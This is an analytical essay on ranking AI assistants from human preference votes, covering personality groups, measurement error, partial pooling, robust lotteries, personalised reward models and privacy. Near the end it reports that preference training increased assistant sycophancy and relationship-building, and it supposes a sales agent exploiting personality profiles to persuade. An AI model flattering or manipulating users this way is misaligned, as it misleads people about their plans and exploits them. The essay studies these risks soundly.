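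Most raters of AI assistants fill in questionnaires online, so their answers are probably closer to the better results. But the habit of agreeing with statements could still create a false link between personality and ratings. It raises openness scores on the BFI-44, and if people who have it also agree that every answer was helpful, open people will seem to give higher ratings. Pairwise votes avoid this particular problem.

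Different habits across countries can even create a reversal. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* reports that a short Big Five test in 19 countries reached acceptable metric equivalence but not full scalar equivalence. With metric equivalence, a one-point difference means the same in every country. The same score means the same level of a trait only with scalar equivalence, so a single cut-off needs it to be fair.

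Suppose that equal numbers of raters come from two equally agreeable countries, but raters in the first choose higher numbers on questionnaires and so score half a standard deviation higher for agreeableness. A cut-off at the second country's median puts 69% of the first country's raters in the "agreeable" group and 50% of the second's. Suppose also that assistant A wins 60% of votes in the first country and 40% in the second, perhaps because it writes the first country's language better. A then wins about 52% of votes in the "agreeable" group and 48% in the other, so personality seems to reverse the ranking even though it has no effect on the votes.

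A separate cut-off for each country would fix the problem in this example. However, "agreeable" would then mean agreeable compared with other people in the same country, and any true difference between the countries would disappear.

Rankings by personality also leave out everyone who refuses the personality test. If half of all users were agreeable, and 80% of them took the test but only 50% of the others did, agreeable users would make up 62% of the sample. Weighting could correct this imbalance only if the company knew each group's true share of users. Even then, the company would not know whether disagreeable people who take the test have the same tastes as those who refuse it.

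The test may also affect the ratings that follow. Papangelis and colleagues suggest that the party story their chatbot used to measure personality may have changed what users expected it could do. If so, people who took the test would rate the same chatbot differently from people who didn't, whatever their personalities. Putting the test after the rating avoids this, though people who dislike the chatbot may leave before taking it.

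### New tasks and new models

Raters can change groups without changing their personalities. Agreeableness scores from two sittings of the BFI-44 had a correlation of only 0.69. At that correlation, a median split into high and low groups would put about a quarter of people in a different group the second time.

A group's favourite can also change with the task. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) asked people what style they wanted from a chatbot in seven kinds of application. Preferred empathy averaged 2.96 for customer service but 2.34 for coding and looking things up. One participant complained that too much empathy there could lead to "obnoxiously long-winded and low-value answers". Preferred formality averaged 2.58 across all applications but 2.10 for games.

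*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) likewise found that the chatbot traits people noticed or considered relevant depended on the situation. More than half picked decency in a task involving appraisal, and profoundness mattered more in emotional conversations. An engaging manner mattered in every task.

These are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether personality groups respond differently to a change of task. But even an equal shift in every group can change one group's favourite and not another's. Suppose raters of average openness score A 0.3 points above B for coding and 0.1 points below B for letters of condolence, and each standard deviation of openness adds 0.2 points to A's lead in both tasks. Raters one standard deviation above average then prefer A for both tasks, while those one standard deviation below prefer A by 0.1 points for coding but B by 0.3 points for letters.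 Choosing each group's assistant from its coding ratings would give the less open group the wrong one for letters.

New models cause a similar problem. If a company replaces A with a blunter version, a finding that agreeable people prefer A over B may no longer hold. A finding that people like a particular feature, such as metaphors, could last longer, because researchers can check how often the new model uses it. They would still have to test whether that taste holds from one model to the next.

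### How a crude group can still expose a problem

Most of these objections concern predictions about individuals. Discovering that an assistant serves some kinds of people badly requires less predictive accuracy. In the example where openness had a correlation of 0.3 with preference, group membership predicted the wrong favourite for 40% of raters. But with 500 raters in each group, all voting according to their preference, the difference between 60% in one group and 40% in the other would be more than six times its standard error. The company would have little doubt that the groups differed, even though it could not reliably predict what any particular member wanted.

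Haslam and colleagues also note that the choice between categories and dimensions shouldn't depend only on whether the categories exist in nature. A company can split a continuous trait into groups for convenience without believing in types, just as a doctor may use a threshold for high blood pressure.

Reporting results separately for each class is useful even when the classes are crude. When Di Cursi and colleagues tested how well language models detect personality in text, overall accuracy hid large differences between how well the models recognised that a trait was present and how well they recognised that it was absent. The failures were visible only in the separate results for the two classes. A pooled win rate can similarly hide that an assistant serves one group of raters poorly.

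*Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 35 students did exercises with a robot coach in their accommodation. The students' personality traits were associated with how satisfied they were and how well they felt they worked with the robot. With only 35 people, this result is tentative, but the researchers could follow it up by comparing what different students said in the interviews afterwards. They might find a fault in the robot that designers could fix for everyone, without sorting future users by personality.

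Sorting errors unrelated to preference make groups look more alike but do not create differences, so a clear gap between groups is more likely to be too small than too large. This doesn't hold if something else, such as nationality or a habit of agreeing, affects both the test score and the judgement, or if a company searches 32 small groups and reports the most striking one. The company would do better to choose one or two groups in advance and confirm any difference with new raters. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that none exists, because a test that misplaces a third of raters can shrink a true gap of seven percentage points to little more than two.

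## What to report besides a single score

Evaluators can report how much raters disagree alongside the pooled score, or they can replace that score with a score for each group, a set of several winners, a prediction for each person, or settings that let people adjust the assistant themselves. Most of these options do not require personality scores.

### A pooled score with its population and spread

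The easiest improvement is to say whose votes a score covers and how much each group counts. "A wins 56% of votes" means more if readers know that the raters were British adults and that the organiser weighted them by age.

Readers also need to know how much raters differ, which takes some repeat votes. Let S be how often a rater who compares A and B twice, on different requests, makes the same choice both times. Let D be how often two different raters make the same choice. The standard deviation of A's win rate from rater to rater is then:

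spread = √((S − D)/2)

In the earlier population, where 60% of raters chose A 80% of the time and 40% chose it 20% of the time, S is 68%, D is about 51%, and the spread is about 29 percentage points. If every rater chose A 56% of the time, the pooled score would be the same but the spread would be zero. Calculating the spread doesn't require a personality test. The spread includes every stable source of disagreement, but it doesn't show who disagrees or why.

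Khalaf and colleagues measure disagreement between known groups of raters. For each pair of models, they calculate the reversal rate, which is the probability that two groups drawn at random, in proportion to their votes, prefer different models. With raters grouped by the language of their requests, the five most divisive pairs among 23 models on Arena had reversal rates of 42% to 47%.

These figures look more dramatic than they are. With two opposing camps, the rate cannot exceed 50%, and it depends only on the size of the camps, not on how strongly they disagree. The highest figure, 46.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, is based on 54 votes from English speakers and 32 from speakers of Polish, Russian and Chinese, with only five of those from Chinese speakers. If all four groups were indifferent between two models, English speakers would still be alone on one side in about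 one pair in eight, so some of the most divisive of the 253 pairs may be due to chance. A better report would give each group's win rate with its margin of error.

### Group scores with partial pooling

Scoring each group separately quickly leaves too few comparisons for precise scores. HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by Petrova and colleagues, collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups. That averages 130 to 190 comparisons per model in each group, so each win rate has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. HUMAINE therefore uses partial pooling, a compromise between one ranking for everybody and an independent ranking for every group.

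Their model starts with a global strength θ for each assistant. It then adds an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, so that an assistant can be stronger among younger raters than among older ones. The adjustments for each characteristic average zero across its groups. For a particular rater, A's advantage over B is:

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB)/√3

Here uA is the sum of A's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage determines the three possible outcomes of a vote:

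P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η)/Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. ν sets how common ties are. When ν is 0.22, about 10% of comparisons between equal assistants are ties.

Two groups can disagree even when A leads overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a global lead of 0.05. A's adjustment is +0.15 among people aged 18 to 34, 0 in the middle group and −0.15 among people aged 55 and over, and all other adjustments are zero. The youngest raters then choose A 51% of the time and B 39%, while the oldest choose A 43% of the time and B 47%.

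The partial pooling comes from how the model estimates the adjustments. It assumes that they are scattered around zero with a typical size τ, and it learns τ for each characteristic from all the models and groups together. An adjustment based on few votes shrinks most of the way to zero, while one based on many votes stays close to what the data show. A standard approximation, with s for the standard error of the group's own result, is:

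estimated adjustment = observed adjustment × τ²/(τ² + s²)

With τ at 0.1, an observed adjustment of 0.2 shrinks to 0.04 if its standard error is 0.2, and to 0.16 if its standard error is 0.05. This shrinkage prevents many of the false reversals that small groups produce.

In the last step, census weighting, the model averages each assistant's adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the real population, and adds the result to the assistant's global strength. If the youngest group makes up 30% of the population and the oldest 40%, A's lead in the example falls from 0.050 to 0.041.

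Partial pooling shrinks real differences as well as false ones, so it can hide a small group's unusual preference. The model only adds its adjustments together, so it would also miss a preference found only among, say, young Republicans. Some participants voted more than once, and because the model has no term for the individual rater, it treats their votes as independent, which makes the margins of error somewhat too narrow.

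A continuous trait could replace the group labels. Each assistant would get a slope β, which says how its strength changes with a rater's trait score z, in standard deviations from the average:

η = (θA − θB) + (βA − βB) × z

The slopes would shrink towards zero in the same way as the group adjustments. Nobody would have to choose a cut-off, and five traits would need five slopes per assistant instead of adjustments for 32 groups. The formula also covers the similarity effect as defined earlier.

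Measurement error would still flatten the slopes. With a two-item agreeableness score, the expected slope is about 64% of the true one, although the model could correct for this if it included the test's reliability. Weighting would also be harder, because a census records age but not agreeableness. The organiser would need personality scores from a representative survey.

The slopes might also be close to zero. In *P1SCO* (2026), people labelled the social content of texts, such as whether a text offered knowledge or support. Their Big Five scores correlated only weakly with the labels they used. An estimate near zero would still be worth publishing if the study had enough raters to detect a useful effect.

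### A set of winners

Group scores still leave the reader to decide what to do when groups disagree. A maximal lottery gives an answer by assigning each assistant a probability, chosen so that an assistant drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the votes, on average, against any single rival. If one assistant beats every other, it gets all the probability. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each gets one third.

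Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the method does not have to force such a cycle into a ranking. It also puts a majority favourite first, which Bradley-Terry may not do. If a company enters a copy of its own model, the two copies split the original's probability, and the other models' probabilities stay the same.

A maximal lottery based on pooled votes can fail to reflect a minority's preferences, and a small change in the mix of raters can change it completely. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups. English speakers choose Model 1 over Model 2, Model 1 over Model 3, and Model 2 over Model 3, each 80% of the time. Spanish speakers share the first and third preferences, but they choose Model 3 over Model 1 80% of the time.

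If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, Model 1 beats both rivals overall and gets all the probability. At 49%, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1 overall, which creates a cycle, and Models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each while Model 2 gets 1%. A shift of two percentage points in the electorate therefore moves about half the probability to Model 3, the model English speakers like least.

A robust lottery guards against this by maximising the lowest win rate that the draw gets against any rival under any plausible mix of groups. The organiser decides how far the mix may move from the one in the data. If it may not move at all, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. If any mix is possible, every group counts as if it were the whole population. The table shows the lowest win rate in each group for several choices in the example:

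| What people get | Lowest win rate, English speakers | Lowest win rate, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Each model with probability 1/3 | 30% | 50% |
| Model 1 or 3, each with probability 1/2 | 35% | 35% |
| Model 1 with probability 2/3, Model 2 with probability 1/3 | 40% | 40% |

The last row shows the robust lottery when any mix is possible. The lottery picks Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third of the time. Among Spanish speakers, its toughest rival is Model 3. Model 1 wins 20% of votes against Model 3 and Model 2 wins 80%, so the lottery averages 40%. Among English speakers, its toughest rival is Model 1, and it again averages 40%.

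The robust lottery leaves out Model 3 because English speakers prefer both other models to it, even though Spanish speakers prefer it to Model 1. This lottery is the safest single policy for people whose group is unknown. An organiser who knows each user's language can do better by giving English speakers Model 1 and Spanish speakers one of the three models at random, with equal probability. Each group's lowest win rate is then 50%, the most any lottery can guarantee.

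Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to 37,109 Arena votes from 2025, again grouped by language. The ordinary maximal lottery contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery was a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes not used in the calculation, more robust lotteries had a higher win rate in the worst-served language and a modestly lower one in the best-served language.

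The list of winners is less certain than the general result. When the researchers recalculated the lottery on resampled votes, OpenAI's o3 also received some of the probability. Chinese speakers cast 2,565 votes, about ten for each pair of models, and with so few votes a method based on the worst case will sometimes pick up a chance result. Personality groups would add another problem, because raters placed in the wrong group make the groups look more alike, and the worst-served group would seem better served than it is.

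A company could treat the models with positive probability as a shortlist and let customers try them, rather than picking one at random. The method can also include a price limit.

### Learning from a person's own choices

A company that knows which answers a user has chosen can try to predict the next choice directly. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) did this for 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. A language model generated possible reasons for a user's choices, and the method kept those that helped predict other choices by the same user. The model then wrote a short description of the user, and the method selected a few informative examples from the user's history.

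The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, with different kinds of help, correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred. The last two rows use a reward model, a version of Llama trained on many people's choices to predict which answer people will prefer.

| Information used | PRISM | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the two answers only | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Demographics | 53.9% | not available |
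| Description of the user, based on past choices | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Examples of the user's past choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Pooled reward model and description of the user | 64.0% | 72.2% |

All the figures are low partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which several AI judges disagreed. A person's choices were more informative than their demographics, but knowing what people in general like helped more than either. The small gains in the last row are well within the margin of error. The examples also helped this model more than the description did, so a summary of someone's character may lose useful information from their choices.

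On Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional known choice, and five choices were enough to beat the version without personal information. Learning a person's taste from scratch takes far more choices. In *EXACT* (2026), separate reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons per person, were only 50% to 59% accurate, depending on the underlying language model. It is better to start with the pooled model and adjust it as a person's choices accumulate.

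Kirk and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with real users, where training on individual preferences worked only slightly better than pooled training. Giving the assistant a written description of the user lowered its ratings to 3.6 points out of 100 below the ordinary model's. Much of that drop came from its shorter answers, so a better prompt might avoid it.

### Do traits add anything once choices are known?

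A rough calculation suggests that a trait would add little to a rater's votes. Suppose, as in the earlier table of sample sizes, that two votes by the same rater on the same two assistants have a correlation of 0.1. One vote then explains about 10% of the variance in raters' underlying taste, and five votes explain 36%. A perfectly measured trait that correlates with this taste at 0.2 explains 4%. Adding the trait to five votes raises the share from 36% to about 37%.

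The trait is more useful for a new user with no history. It could also help when past votes concern very different assistants or tasks, because those votes would be less informative.

In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report much larger benefits from traits, but on synthetic preferences. They had a language model write 1,200 preferences, each reflecting the high or low end of one Big Five trait. Each preference came with a question and four possible answers, one of which suited it. They then asked other models to pick the right answer, given five of the imaginary user's preferences on different subjects.

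Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was right 29% of the time when the five preferences reflected various traits, barely above chance. It was right 63% of the time when all five reflected the same trait as the question, and 76% when labels named that trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time when all five preferences reflected the question's trait and had no labels.

These results show that language models can reason from one trait-based preference to another, but not how well traits predict what real people like, because the researchers built that connection into the data. A real person's history also reflects all five traits at once. The researchers chose matching preferences using the question's trait label, which an assistant would not have. When a search program had to find useful preferences without labels, accuracy was 30%, and 43% after training on which preferences shared a trait.

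Zhao and colleagues checked the material with 15 people. When shown questions matched to their own dominant trait, these people preferred the intended answer 91% of the time. But the researchers do not report how often people with the opposite trait preferred the same answers, so some of the answers may have appealed to people with either trait.

They also ran the test on an existing set of 1,000 synthetic preferences not written with personality in mind. Accuracy was 67.5% with mixed preferences and 82.5% with preferences that shared a trait. This test is less circular, though they still relied on the labels to choose matching preferences.

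Evidence from real people is mixed. The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains 500 survey answers from each of 2,058 Americans, including answers to 279 personality questions, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Researchers have used it to build "digital twins", language models that try to answer new questions as a particular person would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which twins had an accuracy of 0.765 when given only demographics and 0.757 when given 500 of the person's own answers.

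This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin can score well by guessing near the middle of the scale. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise found almost no difference in accuracy between full profiles and demographics (0.748 and 0.746). The full profiles were much better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, which matters more for personalisation. Neither result separates the effect of personality from that of the other answers in the profile.

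*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favours traits. Forty-two people at a Chinese university played a cooperation game with five AI agents, each of which strongly expressed one Big Five trait. Eight language models then predicted whether players would cooperate in each round. When a round in which a player cooperated was compared with one in which a player did not, predictions based on earlier decisions rated cooperation as more likely in the first round 80% of the time. However, people cooperated more with an agent when they scored higher on its trait themselves, and the predictions hardly reflected this.

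Trait scores might therefore have corrected an error that remained even when past decisions were known. But the sample was small, and cooperating with an agent in a game is different from preferring its answers.

The missing test could use the design described earlier, with 20 votes per rater. Researchers would predict each rater's last ten votes from the first vote, the first five or the first ten, with and without the rater's trait scores. If the trait scores improve predictions only when one vote is known, a company has little reason to keep those scores after a user's first few choices.

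### Letting people set the style themselves

A user who wants shorter or blunter answers can ask for them. Nobody has to predict the user's preference, and the user can choose one style for a spreadsheet and another for a letter of condolence.

People's stated wishes seem fairly stable. Two years after PRISM participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, Kirk and colleagues showed them their own descriptions, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits when given the chance, mostly small ones. Participants also found personalisation more acceptable when it relied on their explicit judgements or stated preferences (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than when it inferred what they wanted (53). Psychological characteristics were among the least acceptable sources of information.

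A setting helps only if the assistant follows it well, and the poor results for written descriptions show that it may not. Some users also can't say what they like until they see it, and sliders like those in the experiment by Chevi and colleagues would help them.

A company still needs pooled votes to choose the default settings, because people who never open the settings will get them. If most users change the settings, raters should change them too before they vote. Otherwise an assistant may lose votes for a tone that its users could have switched off.

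### Profiles and persuasion

Collecting personality scores creates a privacy risk that collecting votes between two answers mostly avoids, because a trait score describes a person and could be useful to an employer, an insurer or an advertiser. Users may not know that a profile exists, because companies can infer traits from ordinary data. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) lists social media activity, video interviews and contributions to software projects among the possible sources.

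Inferred profiles may also be wrong. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave very similar answers to most personality questions when it analysed the same conversations again, but its trait scores had large errors, including a sharp overestimate of openness. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), scores that a language model inferred directly from 46 users' profiles were less accurate than assigning everyone the population average. A method that considered several interpretations of each profile did better.

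The models in these studies may also be biased towards favourable judgements of people. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma to identify the trait behind a stated preference, it recognised high levels of a trait every time but low levels at most 40% of the time. A disagreeable or conventional user could therefore get an assistant suited to someone more agreeable or open.

An accurate profile poses a different danger because it can help a company persuade people. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements for people high and low in a trait. Participants said which advertisement in each pair was more effective. In the larger of two experiments, with 471 people, each standard deviation increase in openness was associated with a 0.16 standard deviation stronger preference for the advertisement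 aimed at open people. The effect was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for extraversion and zero for agreeableness. Agreeableness had no significant effect in the smaller experiment either.

Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities made no significant difference, so disclosure may offer little protection. But the participants only judged how persuasive the messages were and did not have to buy a phone.

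The experiment is also relevant to ordinary votes, because it shows that people's openness can affect which text they prefer when the texts are written to differ on that trait. Two assistants' answers to the same request will usually differ less on it, so 0.16 is probably near the upper end of what to expect from openness.

Conversation may offer more opportunities for influence than a single advertisement. In the game that Zhang and colleagues studied, people cooperated in 71% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 55% with the extraverted one. The agents also made different decisions, so tone alone may not explain the gap. Still, people cooperated more with agents that shared their traits, which suggests that a sales agent could use a customer's profile to match their personality.

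### Preferred answers and good answers

None of these alternatives corrects for people preferring answers that are wrong or harmful. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader score answers from 1 to 10 on several qualities. Training on people's preferences, whether pooled or individual, raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.63. It also raised specificity by 0.46 points.

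Participants gave higher ratings for all three. Among conversations of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. Specificity can make an answer more useful, but flattery may make someone more confident in a bad plan. A model that learns one person's preferences could learn which kind of flattery works on them.

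If every group likes flattery, the most flattering assistant can win in every group, so neither group scores nor robust lotteries protect against this. Organisers should therefore test accuracy separately and, for advice about health or money, check how people fare afterwards. Raters' votes on trustworthiness are a poor substitute because most of them in HUMAINE were ties.

### Which report fits which decision

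What to report depends mainly on whether different people can have different assistants. A school that must choose one assistant for all its pupils cannot use a separate ranking for each personality group, but it can check that its choice does not serve some pupils badly. A shortlist is more useful to a company that offers several models, and a company with a long record of a user's choices can recommend a model to that user.

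| Decision | What to report or use | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant for everyone | Pooled score weighted to the actual users, with its spread | A known population and some repeat votes | The spread does not show who is dissatisfied |
| Checking whether an assistant fails a group | Group scores with partial pooling | Group labels and many votes | Shrinkage can hide a small group's real preference |
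| A shortlist for users whose group is unknown | Robust lottery | Enough votes on every pair in every group | Chance results can determine the worst case |
| A recommendation for a regular user | Pooled model adjusted to the person's own choices | A history of choices and permission to use it | The model can learn to flatter |
| Tone, length and format | Settings that the user controls | An assistant that follows them | Many users may keep the default |
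| Finding out whether personality matters | A slope for each trait | Volunteers, a long questionnaire and repeat votes | The profiles could serve other purposes |

Only the last of these decisions requires a personality test, and researchers can make it with a consenting sample without profiling every user.
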